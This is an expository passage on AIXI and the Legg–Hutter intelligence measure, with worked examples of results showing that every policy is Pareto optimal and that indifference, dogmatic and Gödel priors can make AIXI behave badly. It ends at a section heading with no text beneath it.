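# Negative results about AIXI's optimality and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

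## AIXI, the Legg–Hutter measure and what "optimal" can mean

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent initially assumes only that some computer program could generate its world's behaviour. It gives every such program an initial probability, with shorter programs getting more, updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds again counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by construction.

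Hutter argued that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. From 2010 on, Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore, Jan Leike and Hutter proved theorems that undercut this claim. They showed that AIXI lacks some of the properties that had made it look optimal, and that others belong to every agent or depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

### The agent and its environment

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The actions, observations and rewards so far make up the history. A policy is a rule that uses the history to pick the next action or to give each possible action a probability. An environment is a rule that returns an observation and a reward, given the history and the agent's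 latest action. It may also involve chance. The letter π stands for a policy, ν for any environment and μ for the true one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and sensors, and whose reward might come from a human supervisor.

The reinforcement learning literature usually assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, and often that the agent can get from any state to any other. The theory of AIXI drops both assumptions. The next reward may depend on the entire history, and the environment may contain traps, which are regions that the agent cannot leave and where it can get little reward. The theory still makes the strong assumption that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions.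 Leike notes that this fits a chess program better than a machine whose own hardware is part of the world.

Since an infinite sum of rewards may grow without limit, the agent discounts later rewards. Under geometric discounting each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the step before. With γ = 0.9, the value of a policy π in an environment μ is

V(π, μ) = the expected value of 0.1·r₁ + 0.09·r₂ + 0.081·r₃ + …

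where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The weights sum to 1, so value always lies between 0 and 1. A steady reward of 0.5 has value 0.5. A policy that earns nothing for 22 steps and then 1 forever has value 0.9²², or about 0.098. Partway through a history, the same weights apply again from the present step onward.

The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry all but a small fraction ε of the weight. After k steps a weight of 0.9ᵏ remains, so the effective horizon is 22 steps for ε = 0.1 and 44 steps for ε = 0.01. Two policies that act alike for the first 44 steps therefore differ in value by at most 0.01 in any environment. Several of the later proofs use this bound.

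The horizon stays the same length under geometric discounting, but grows under some other schemes. If the reward at step t has a weight proportional to 1/t², the horizon for ε = 0.1 is about nine times the agent's age, so an agent at step 100 looks about 900 steps ahead. Hutter found a horizon proportional to age appealing, and remarked that people of age k seldom plan for more than the next k years. His original model summed undiscounted rewards up to a chosen horizon, and he considered that choice the only significant arbitrariness in it.

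### Programs, complexity and prediction

The other arbitrary choice is the programming language. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine is one that can simulate all the others. Choosing the language means choosing one universal machine as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on the reference machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost surely has a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the string prints it. The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is, in essence, the length of the shortest program that computes the environment's responses or their probabilities.

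A universal prior is a starting belief that gives every computable environment positive weight. The standard one gives an environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. By convention, no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.

Ray Solomonoff used a prior of this kind in 1964 to predict sequences of bits. His method takes every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far, weights it by 2^(−length), and predicts whichever next bit has more total weight. Suppose a program of K bits generates the true sequence. Each time the method makes an error, the programs that output the wrong bit or no further bit hold at least half of the remaining weight, and they are discarded. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−K), the weight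 of the true program, so the method makes at most K errors, even on an infinite sequence.

A different reference machine would give different complexities, but the difference has a limit. Take two universal machines, U and U′. Some program on U′, an interpreter, makes U′ behave exactly like U. Anyone can put that interpreter in front of a program for U and run the result on U′. Hence, for every string x,

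K(x) on U′ ≤ K(x) on U + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. This is the invariance theorem. The bound on prediction errors shifts by the same constant: with a 100-bit interpreter, the 50-bit sequence costs at most 150 errors on the new machine. Leike adds the caveat that the constant may be large, so that no guarantee for a fixed number of steps holds on all machines at once. In the long run prediction succeeds even on a terrible machine.

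This result weakens only a little when the sequence is noisy. If the sequence comes from a computable probability distribution μ, even a predictor that knows μ will make mistakes, and Hutter's overview *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) bounds how many more the universal predictor makes. If the informed predictor is expected to make 1,000 errors and μ has complexity 50, the universal predictor is expected to make at most about 440 more. This bound grows only with the square root of the informed predictor's errors. Hutter considered sequence prediction solved, computing time aside. But Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI.

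### Defining AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

AIXI carries Solomonoff's method over from predicting to acting. The universal mixture, written ξ (xi), is the weighted average of all environments under the universal prior. Because value is an expected sum, the value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

V(π, ξ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν

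AIXI is the policy that maximizes this quantity:

AIXI = arg max over π of V(π, ξ)

Several policies may tie for the maximum, and any of them counts as AIXI. The agent plans by averaging over the environment's possible responses, assuming it will take the best action after each one, averaging again, and so on to the horizon. Each observation shifts weight away from environments in which it was unlikely. An agent that maximizes expected value under its own prior is Bayes-optimal, and AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal prior. The sum also includes some environments that may stop responding, which Leike and Hutter describe as primarily a technical trick.

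Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." Their score, written Υ (upsilon), puts this into symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν

The right-hand side is the value of π in the universal mixture, so AIXI scores highest. This formula is Leike and Hutter's version; the 2007 original used a slightly smaller class of environments and had no explicit discounting. No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains heaven, the environment that gives reward 1 forever, and hell, which gives reward 0 forever, and every policy is scored on both.

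A toy case makes the formula concrete. Suppose that the agent has two buttons, A and B, that γ is 0.9, and that only three environments exist, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits and so with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Button A pays 0.5 in all of them, and they differ in button B:

- In Plain (1 bit), B pays 0.
- In Prize (2 bits), B pays 1.
- In Pit (3 bits), B pays 0, and after the first press of B both buttons pay 0 forever.

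| Policy | Value in Plain | Value in Prize | Value in Pit | Score Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Try B once, then keep to B if it paid and to A if it did not | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.475 |

The last policy loses one reward of 0.5 in Plain, which lowers its value there by 0.05. It finds the prize in Prize and forfeits all reward in Pit. Its score is ½ × 0.45 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 0 = 0.475, the highest any policy can reach. Pressing A first would only delay trying B, since A gives the same reward in every environment and the agent learns nothing from it. If B gives 0, the agent rules out Prize. The remaining weights are 1/2 for Plain and 1/8 for Pit, which correspond to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and A is then the better button.

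This policy is AIXI for the toy class. It has a one-in-seven chance of ending up in hell, which is Pit's share of the total weight. The policy is still optimal for the class because Pit has the longest program and therefore the least weight. An agent that knew its environment in advance would average 0.5625. No single policy can reach that average, because it would have to press B in Prize and never press it in Pit, and the two look identical until the first press.

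No program can compute AIXI. Leike proved that no program can even converge on its actions by repeatedly revising its guesses, although Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had described AIXI as computable in this sense. For any ε > 0, however, a program can converge in this way on a policy whose value is within ε of the maximum.

### Candidate senses of "optimal"

AIXI is meant to earn high reward in whichever environment turns out to be the true one. This goal leaves open how an agent should trade success in one environment against failure in another. Each notion of optimality specifies a different trade-off, and the toy class is enough to distinguish these notions.

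| Notion | What it demands | Toy policies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the known environment | The highest attainable value in the true environment, after every history | None in all three environments |
| Pareto optimal | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Always A; Try B once |
| Balanced Pareto optimal | No other policy has a higher weighted average of values, which is to say a higher Legg–Hutter score | Try B once |
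| Strongly asymptotically optimal | In every environment, value converges with probability 1 to the best attainable from where the agent then is | Try B once |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | The same convergence, but only for the running average over time | Try B once |
| Low regret | In every environment, the reward lost since the start, compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps | None |

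Always B fails the Pareto test because trying B once does as well in Prize and Pit and better in Plain. Always A passes because a policy can beat 0.5 in Prize only by pressing B at some point, which lowers its value in Pit.

In the asymptotic entries, trying B once counts as optimal even in Pit, where it sends the agent to hell, because the best attainable value from then on is 0 and the agent attains it. Regret is counted from the first step, so it includes the loss from pressing B. In Pit, the policy that tries B loses 0.5 at every later step, and in Prize, a policy that never presses B loses just as much. Randomizing does not help, because any fixed probability of ever pressing B leaves a loss that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments.

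Leike's list also includes a reward of 1 at every step, which is impossible in many environments, and a stricter form of asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to come close to the best value by a set time with high probability. It lists Bayes optimality separately from balanced Pareto optimality, though for a given prior both pick out the same score-maximizing policies.

Of the notions in the table, only balanced Pareto optimality depends on the weights 2^(−K(ν)), and therefore on the reference machine. The other notions evaluate an agent in each environment separately, so the choice of machine can matter only through the agent built with it.

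### What Hutter proved and what he expected

In 2000 Hutter called an agent universal if it does not depend on the true environment and can learn any learnable task. He called it universally optimal if, in addition, no program could learn significantly faster, counted in steps of interaction. He expected AIXI "to be universally optimal" and named this as his main claim, but he did not offer a proof. He reasoned that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth, that an agent that knows the truth acts optimally, and that, by analogy with Solomonoff's predictor, no other agent should learn faster. He thought the choice of universal machine affected the model only "slightly".

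The analogy was the weak point, and Hutter himself recognized much of the problem. One of his examples has two environments in which the first action determines all future reward. In one, action 0 leads to heaven and action 1 to hell, and in the other the effects are swapped. Any first action loses all future reward in one of the two environments, so no agent can come close to the best total in both.

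Another example works like a combination lock. One fixed action out of N gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0, so an agent that does not know the right action may fail N − 1 times before finding it. Specifying that action takes about K = log₂ N bits, so the failures grow like 2^K, whereas a predictor makes at most K errors on a sequence of complexity K. For K = 20, that means more than a million failures against about 20 errors. The predictor does better because it sees the right answer after each mistake, while the agent learns only that one action was wrong. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concludes more generally that no active agent can have error bounds like those for prediction.

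This left Hutter unsure what universal optimality should mean, and he wrote that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove." He then proposed a less demanding standard, which counts the steps in AIXI's own history at which an agent that knew the true environment would have acted differently, rather than comparing total rewards. Under this standard, a fatal first choice between heaven and hell counts as a single wrong decision. Hutter claimed that the share of wrong decisions would fall to zero for every problem "of relevance", though he allowed that it might not in some strange environments.

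He also identified the gap in the argument. The mixture's predictions converge to the truth for the actions the agent takes, but choosing well also requires good predictions about the actions it does not take, and he had no general result for those. Hutter's 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proves on-policy convergence, meaning that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. In the toy class, an agent that presses only A predicts its income perfectly and never learns what B does. Even so, the book, as Leike quotes it, repeated the expectation from 2000 that AIXI would prove universally optimal.

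Hutter published most of his optimality results in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). He called a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward converges to the best possible in every environment of the class. One theorem in the paper states that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too.

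The proof compares policies by the sum of their shortfalls across environments, weighted by the prior. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest such sum of all policies, so its sum is at most Δ, the sum for the self-optimizing policy. Its shortfall in any one environment ν, multiplied by the weight w(ν), cannot exceed its whole sum, so the shortfall is at most Δ/w(ν). Δ shrinks to zero over time, so the shortfall does too.

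The theorem applies to some classes of environments, such as certain ones with finitely many states in which the agent can always find its way back. It does not apply to the class of all computable environments, for which Hutter designed AIXI. That class contains the heaven-and-hell pair, so no policy is self-optimizing for it and the theorem's premise fails.

The two Pareto theorems require no assumption about the class of environments. If some policy did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one, it would have a higher weighted average, since every environment has positive weight. But AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition, so it is Pareto optimal. The balanced version follows just as directly, and it limits how much another policy can gain over AIXI. If a policy loses 0.01 of value in an environment of weight 1/2 and loses nothing elsewhere, it can gain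 at most 0.04 in an environment of weight 1/8. When the weights are far apart, a policy could still gain a lot in a low-weight environment while losing only a little in a high-weight one, and the weights depend on the reference machine.

Hutter presented Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. He still listed it first among the senses in which AIXI is optimal in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and added that AIXI was "likely also optimal in other/stronger senses".

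## Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal relies only on AIXI maximizing an average in which every environment has positive weight. The proof doesn't depend on the particular weights 2^(−K(ν)), so an agent that maximizes the average under any other positive weights is also Pareto optimal.

In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments and in any larger class. This includes a policy that always takes the same action and one that chooses its actions to minimize its expected reward. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains true, but it no longer gives a reason to prefer AIXI to other policies.

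### The buddy environment

Suppose a deterministic policy π′ dominates a deterministic policy π. Then π′ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one, called ρ. The proof derives a contradiction by constructing an environment in which π′ does worse than π.

Since the two policies earn different amounts in ρ, they must act differently there at some point. Until then they take the same actions, so some history is possible under both policies and leads them to different actions. We pick a shortest such history and call its length k − 1, so the policies choose different actions at step k.

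Leike and Hutter call the following environment a buddy environment of π. For the first k − 1 steps, it replays this history's observations and rewards, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step k is the one that π takes after this history, the reward is 1 at that step and forever after. Otherwise, the reward is 0 at that step and forever after.

During the replay, both policies see the history on which they agree, so they act alike and collect the same rewards. At step k, π goes to heaven and the rival goes to hell. Their values differ by the entire discount weight from step k onward, which is γ^(k−1) under geometric discounting. This difference is positive, so the rival does worse than π in the buddy environment and does not dominate π. The argument works for any π and any rival, so no policy dominates any other.

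Some discount schemes give no weight to rewards after a final step. For these schemes, the proof works only if step k comes no later than that final step. It always does, because a later split between the two policies could not have affected the value of either one in ρ.

The buddy environment must also belong to the class, which means that some program must compute it. Such a program exists even when π is a policy that no program can compute, such as AIXI, because the program never has to run π. It only stores a finite list of observations and rewards, together with the single action that π takes at step k. It may be impossible to work out what that action is, but with two buttons, one program rewards A at step k, another rewards B, and one of the two computes the buddy environment.

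### A split at step 5

Suppose γ is 0.9, π always presses button A, and the rival presses A four times and then B forever. The replayed history gives a reward of 0.5 at each of the first four steps, which adds 0.172 to each policy's value. From step 5 onward, π receives 1 at every step, which adds 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, while the rival receives nothing more. The value of π is therefore 0.828, and the rival's is 0.172. Different rewards in the replay would shift both values equally and leave the gap at 0.656.

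A later split produces a smaller gap. If the policies first differ at step 45, the rival loses only 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 0.01. Ignoring such small losses would not fix the criterion. By the bound behind the effective horizon, two deterministic policies that agree for the first k − 1 steps can differ in value by at most γ^(k−1) in any environment. The buddy environment reaches this maximum, so the rival loses at least as much there as it gains in any other environment. A test that compared a rival's largest gain with its largest loss would therefore pass every deterministic policy too.

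### Policies that use chance

The 2015 proof covers deterministic policies, and Leike extended it in 2016 to stochastic ones. Two stochastic policies may take the same action by luck, so the proof looks for a history at which their probabilities differ. There π gives some action, call it α, a higher probability than the rival does, because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. The buddy environment replays the history and then sends the agent to heaven if it takes α and to hell if it does not. Under geometric discounting, π's advantage is

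(probability of α under π − probability of α under the rival) × probability of the history × γ^(k−1)

The middle factor is the chance that the agent's random choices match the actions in the history. Suppose both policies choose their first four actions by coin flip, and at step 5, after one history, π presses A with probability 0.7 and the rival with probability 0.4. The advantage of π is then 0.3 × 1/16 × 0.656, or about 0.012. Any positive advantage is enough to show that the rival does not Pareto dominate π.

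The proof needs a small repair. Leike's environment replays the observations and rewards in the history regardless of what the agent does, but his formula counts only the runs in which the agent's actions match the history. Suppose both policies choose their first action by coin flip, after which π repeats its choice and the rival switches. In an environment that checks only whether the second action is A, each policy reaches heaven half the time, so π has no advantage. Sending the agent to hell for any earlier departure from the history restores the advantage. A program can also check for this, so the theorem still holds.

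The 2016 version also requires slightly less of the class. The class must contain the computable environments that always return an observation and a reward, but it need not contain those that may stop responding.

### How small a class can be

Every buddy environment is a partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states. In such a process, each move between states depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and the agent sees observations and rewards but not the state. The buddy environment for a split at step 5 needs seven states, five to count the steps plus heaven and hell. Leike and Hutter point out that Pareto optimality is therefore trivial even for the class of all finite-state partially observable Markov decision processes, which is much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

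The result also doesn't depend on traps. We can change the last part of the buddy environment so that it gives reward 1 at step k for π's action and 0 for any other, then gives 1 at every later step whatever the action. The rival policy now loses only one reward. With γ = 0.9 and a split at step 5, this lowers its value by 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066, which is enough to stop it from dominating π. Every policy would therefore still be Pareto optimal if we excluded environments with irreversible mistakes, provided that the class kept environments like this one.

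The result depends on the premise that, for every history and every action, the class contains an environment that rewards only that action at that moment. Without this premise, Pareto optimality can exclude policies. For example, if the class contains only the heaven-and-hell environment in which starting with A leads to heaven and starting with B leads to hell, any policy with a nonzero probability of starting with B fails, because always starting with A does better. Adding the mirror-image environment makes every policy Pareto optimal. A policy that starts with A with probability p then has value p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, so no policy can do better in one without doing worse in the other.

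The toy class of Plain, Prize and Pit changes more gradually. Always B is not Pareto optimal there because the policy that tries B once dominates it. That policy no longer dominates Always B once the class includes the corresponding buddy environment, which gives reward 0 at the first step and then, at the second, leads to heaven after B and hell after A.

| Policy | Plain | Prize | Pit | Added environment |
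|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Try B once, then keep to B only if it paid | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Try B up to twice, then keep to B only if it paid | 0.405 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Trying B once no longer dominates Always B, but trying it twice does. A second buddy environment, with the decision at step 3, would rule out that policy, but one that tries B three times would still dominate. No finite number of buddy environments is enough. Once the class contains one for every step, a policy that matches Always B in all of them must press B after any run of zeros. It therefore earns nothing in Plain either, so Always B is Pareto optimal. The class of all computable environments contains this whole series and a similar series for every other policy.

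Pareto optimality is also a meaningful constraint when policies are judged by only a few standards. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two players with different beliefs and goals who build a machine to act for both of them, and derived a recursion that any Pareto optimal policy for the machine must satisfy. The machine's policy is judged by two expected utilities, whereas AIXI's is judged by a separate value in every computable environment.

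Papers on AIXI still cite its Pareto optimality. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) includes it among AIXI's "nice optimality results", and *Quantum AIXI* (2025) states it without qualification. AIXI is Pareto optimal in both papers, but so is every other policy, since both define AIXI over classes to which the 2015 theorem applies. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, more aptly describes the notion as "too weak to be useful". Catt also attributes the weakness of AIXI's optimality properties to its lack of exploration. That may be right for some of them, but it cannot explain the weakness of Pareto optimality, because the proof does not depend on what AIXI does and applies equally to an agent that explores all the time.

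### Weighting the environments

One objection is that buddy environments are contrived and should not be enough to rule out an improvement. If a rival policy gains in a thousand ordinary environments and loses only in one that replays four rewards and then rewards pressing a particular button, most people would call the rival better. Hutter made a similar point in 2002, well before the triviality theorem. He noted that a significant gain in many environments may be desirable even if it brings a small loss in a few others, so he added the balanced, weighted version.

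With a weighted average, a loss in one environment need not prevent a rival policy from scoring higher overall. Suppose the shortest program for the buddy environment in the step-5 example has 30 bits, so its weight is about one in a billion. The rival's loss of 0.656 there lowers its weighted average by about 0.0000000006. A gain of 0.01 in an environment of weight 1/8 raises the average by 0.00125, about two million times as much.

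But these weights are a prior, and someone has to choose it. In the mirror-image pair, starting with A is better than starting with B exactly when the environment that rewards A has the larger weight. If program length sets the weights, which environment that is depends on the reference machine. The choice of machine also matters for the 30-bit buddy environment. A different universal machine could run it from a 1-bit program, which would give it a weight of 1/2. The rival's loss there would then lower its weighted total by 0.328. All other environments together would have a weight of at most 1/2, and the rival can gain at most 0.656 in any of them, so its total could never exceed that of the policy that always presses A.

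## Universal priors that make AIXI misbehave

A universal prior can use any positive weights that sum to at most 1 and that a program can approximate from below. The standard weights 2^(−K(ν)) are one example. If we shrink all the weights of a universal prior by the same factor and add the freed weight to one favoured environment, we get another universal prior, because every weight is still positive.

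In 2015 Leike and Hutter constructed two universal priors that make AIXI behave badly. Under the indifference prior, AIXI has no preference between any two policies. Under the dogmatic prior, it follows whatever computable policy the prior's designer chose. In 2016 Leike added the Gödel prior, under which a computable variant of AIXI cannot act.

### The indifference prior

This construction applies to an agent with a finite lifetime m, meaning that it gives no weight to rewards after step m. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. We start from an ordinary universal machine U and build a new machine U′, which treats the first m bits of each program as a mask and the rest as a program for U. If the mask bit for a step is 1, U′ flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to U. It passes all other actions, including those after step m, to U unchanged.

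U′ is universal, since a mask of m zeros makes it behave exactly like U. But each program for U now comes in 2^m versions, one per mask, and all of them have the same length and therefore the same weight. For a lifetime of two steps, U receives the following inputs:

| Agent's actions | Mask 00 | Mask 01 | Mask 10 | Mask 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 0, 1 | 01 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
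| 1, 0 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 01 |
| 1, 1 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |

Every row contains each possible input exactly once. Suppose a program for U gives a reward only after the actions 1, 0. Whatever the agent does, exactly one of the program's four versions gives the reward. For every other program, the total reward across its versions is also the same whatever the agent does, so the expected reward doesn't depend on the actions.

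Over the first m steps, each sequence of observations and rewards has the same probability under every sequence of actions, so a policy can't do better by reacting to observations. All policies tie for the maximum, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the proof replaces the exclusive-or with modular addition.

The mask must cover the agent's whole lifetime, because actions after step m still affect the agent's value. Geometric discounting has no last step, so a finite mask can make the agent only approximately indifferent between policies. With γ = 0.9 and a 44-bit mask, the values of any two policies under the mixture differ by at most 0.01.

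Solomonoff's predictor has a similar weakness, since its error bound gives no guarantee about the first m predictions if the shortest program is longer than m bits. A bad machine can therefore delay learning for predictors as well as for agents, but the dogmatic prior can permanently prevent an agent from learning what it most needs to know.

### The dogmatic prior

We choose any computable policy π, the dogma, and any universal mixture ξ. Then we define an environment D that produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ does as long as the agent's actions match π. From the first action that departs from π, D gives reward 0 forever. Because π is computable, a program can check whether the agent has followed π, so D belongs to the class.

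The dogmatic prior puts half of the weight on D and shrinks the original prior by a factor of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number:

ξ′ = ½ · D + (ε/2) · ξ

Suppose the agent has obeyed π so far. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each part by the probability that this part gave to the observations and rewards the agent has received. Since D copies ξ, this probability is the same number P for both. The updated weights are

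weight of D = ½P / (½P + (ε/2)P) = 1/(1 + ε)

weight of ξ = (ε/2)P / (½P + (ε/2)P) = ε/(1 + ε)

P cancels, so the weights don't change as long as the agent obeys. With ε = 0.1, they stay at 10/11 and 1/11.

The agent still learns a great deal in the meantime. Within ξ, weight shifts towards the environments that predicted well, and D includes the improved predictions. But D and ξ differ only in what they predict after disobedience, and an obedient agent never gets evidence about that.

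Obeying π has the same value in D as in ξ, and therefore in ξ′ too. Suppose this value is 0.3. Any other action is worth 0 in D and at most 1 in ξ, so with ε = 0.1 it is worth at most

10/11 × 0 + 1/11 × 1 ≈ 0.09

The agent therefore obeys. In general, if π's value in ξ exceeds ε after an obedient history, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one.

The agent deviates from π only if following π looks almost worthless. If the agent thinks another action would be worth 0.8 in ξ, that action is worth 0.8/11, or about 0.07, in ξ′, so the agent would switch only if the value of π fell below 0.07. An operator could try to force a switch by withholding rewards, but a smaller ε makes this very hard. With γ = 0.9, one reward of 1 in every hundred steps keeps the value of π at about 0.000003 or more. That is enough to prevent a switch if ε is one in a million and the agent's estimates are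 accurate.

D gives probability zero to any reward after disobedience. If AIXI disobeyed once and then received even a tiny reward, it would rule out D and be left with ξ, updated on everything it had seen. AIXI can calculate this in advance, but it still obeys because it estimates that disobeying would very probably lose it all future reward.

In the toy class of Plain, Prize and Pit, Pit already serves as the punishing environment for the dogma "always press A". All three environments give a reward of 0.5 per step while the agent presses A, but Pit gives nothing after the first B. Applying the dogmatic construction with ε = 0.1 raises Pit's probability from 14% to 93%. Trying B once is then worth about 0.04, compared with 0.5 for pressing A forever. If the true environment is Prize, AIXI receives 0.5 at every step and never finds the button that gives 1.

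In the toy class, a less extreme prior is enough to stop AIXI from ever exploring. If Pit's shortest program had 2 bits instead of 3, its weight would be 1/4, and always pressing A would score 0.5, compared with 0.475 for trying B once.

The 2015 proof requires the mixture ξ to be an environment in the class. Leike removed this requirement by giving each environment its own punishing copy. He assigns weight ε to the original mixture and 1 − ε to the copies, and these weights also stay fixed while the agent obeys.

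### AIXI can imitate any computable policy

The dogmatic prior guarantees that AIXI follows π only while π's expected value is above ε. This condition gives little protection against very bad policies, because ε can be as small as we like and, with discounting, AIXI needs to follow π for only a limited time to earn almost the same value as π.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and we want AIXI's value to be within 0.01 of π's in every environment. The two policies only need to act alike for the first 44 steps. There are finitely many histories of up to 44 steps, because the agent has finitely many actions and the environment has finitely many responses. The policy π has positive value in ξ after each of these histories, since ξ always includes an environment that fits the history and gives reward from then on. We choose an ε below the smallest of these values. With the resulting prior, AIXI follows π for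 the first 44 steps in every environment, even an uncomputable one, so their values differ by less than 0.01.

The policy could be to do nothing. It could also be a computable policy that nearly minimizes expected reward, which is how AIXI can score near the bottom of the Legg–Hutter scale. With a finite lifetime, the policy doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can list all its actions. For every deterministic policy, there is then a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy until the end of its lifetime.

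A dogmatic prior goes further than the indifference prior, under which a policy is optimal only because it ties with all the others. It makes each action of the policy it was built for strictly better than the alternatives.

### Getting a third of the bits right

Earlier theory had not settled whether AIXI at least succeeds in simpler kinds of problems. Leike and Hutter showed that this depends on the prior, even in sequence prediction, where Solomonoff's method works well.

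Suppose the agent must predict the next bit of a sequence, gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then sees the bit. The sequence is all zeros, and the dogma is to answer 1, 1, 0 over and over. This policy is right a third of the time. With γ = 0.9, its value cycles through 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, depending on how soon the next correct answer is due. All three are well above 0.1, and a small enough ε is also below the agent's estimates in the early steps, before they have settled.

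AIXI therefore follows the dogma forever and gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. AIXI soon becomes almost certain that the next bit will be 0, but it still answers 1 two times out of three because it expects that answering 0 when the dogma prescribes 1 would send it to hell.

With a row of slot machines, a dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI on any machine that pays something on average. In environments with multiple states, it can keep AIXI in any loop that yields some reward. Leike concluded that any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, is vulnerable if the class of environments it considers includes some with irrecoverable mistakes and the designer may set the prior weights freely.

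### The Gödel prior

AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter also defined a computable variant called AIXItl, which works within limits on computing time (t) and program length (l). It considers programs that output both an action and a promise, which is a lower bound on the value of the program's own policy. To guard against false promises, AIXItl acts only on programs that it has verified:

1. It goes through every proof up to a fixed length in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It keeps each program of at most l bits for which it finds a proof that the program never promises too much.
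2. At every step of interaction, it runs all the verified programs for up to t computing steps each and takes the action of the program with the highest promise.

Leike constructed a machine on which no program passes the verification. At interaction step k, this machine first spends k computing steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it finds one, it outputs a claimed value of 2, which is too high because value never exceeds 1. Otherwise, it runs the program as the ordinary machine U would.

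The search never succeeds exactly when Peano arithmetic is consistent, and in that case both machines produce the same output for every program. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove that the search never succeeds. It can prove that if the search ever succeeds, every program outputs a false claim about its reward. A proof that even one program's claims are sound would therefore prove that the search never succeeds. No such proof exists, so AIXItl has no verified program and no action to take, however high its limits are set.

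The ordinary machine and the Gödel machine assign the same weights, so AIXI behaves identically on both. The failure comes from how the Gödel machine is described, and it affects only an agent that has to prove things about that machine. A stronger formal system might verify programs on this machine, but the construction works against any system that cannot prove its own consistency, so the stronger system would fail on a new machine built the same way.

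Leike thought AIXItl needlessly complicated. A program can converge on a nearly optimal policy, and stopping it after a fixed time gives a computable agent that doesn't need proofs. The Gödel prior isn't a problem for such an agent, but dogmatic priors still are, because they mislead the agent it approximates.

### How far apart the machines are

One might hope that only very exotic machines cause such trouble. A natural way to measure how exotic a machine is would be the length of the interpreter needed to run one machine on another, which is also the constant in the invariance theorem. Leike gave upper bounds for all three constructions, where U is the ordinary machine and U′ the bad one:

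| Prior | Extra bits to run U′ on U | Extra bits to run U on U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, the right-hand column gives 4 bits. A machine that achieves this reads the first four bits of each program and runs the rest on U. Unless those four bits are 0000, it switches to reward 0 forever as soon as the agent departs from π. The original mixture then has 1/16 of the weight, so no departure from π is ever worth more than about 0.06. Reducing ε to one in a million still takes only 20 bits.

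In the other direction, the length depends mostly on how complicated U and the dogma are. A policy such as "always press A" has a very short program, so allowing only machines with short interpreters for each other would exclude elaborate dogmas well before simple ones.

The Gödel prior's entry is 0 because the two machines produce the same outputs. Programs written for the Gödel machine therefore also run unchanged on U, so the bound in that row's middle column is looser than necessary. Two machines can be identical by this measure even though AIXItl can act with one and not with the other.

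### Why prediction survives a bad prior

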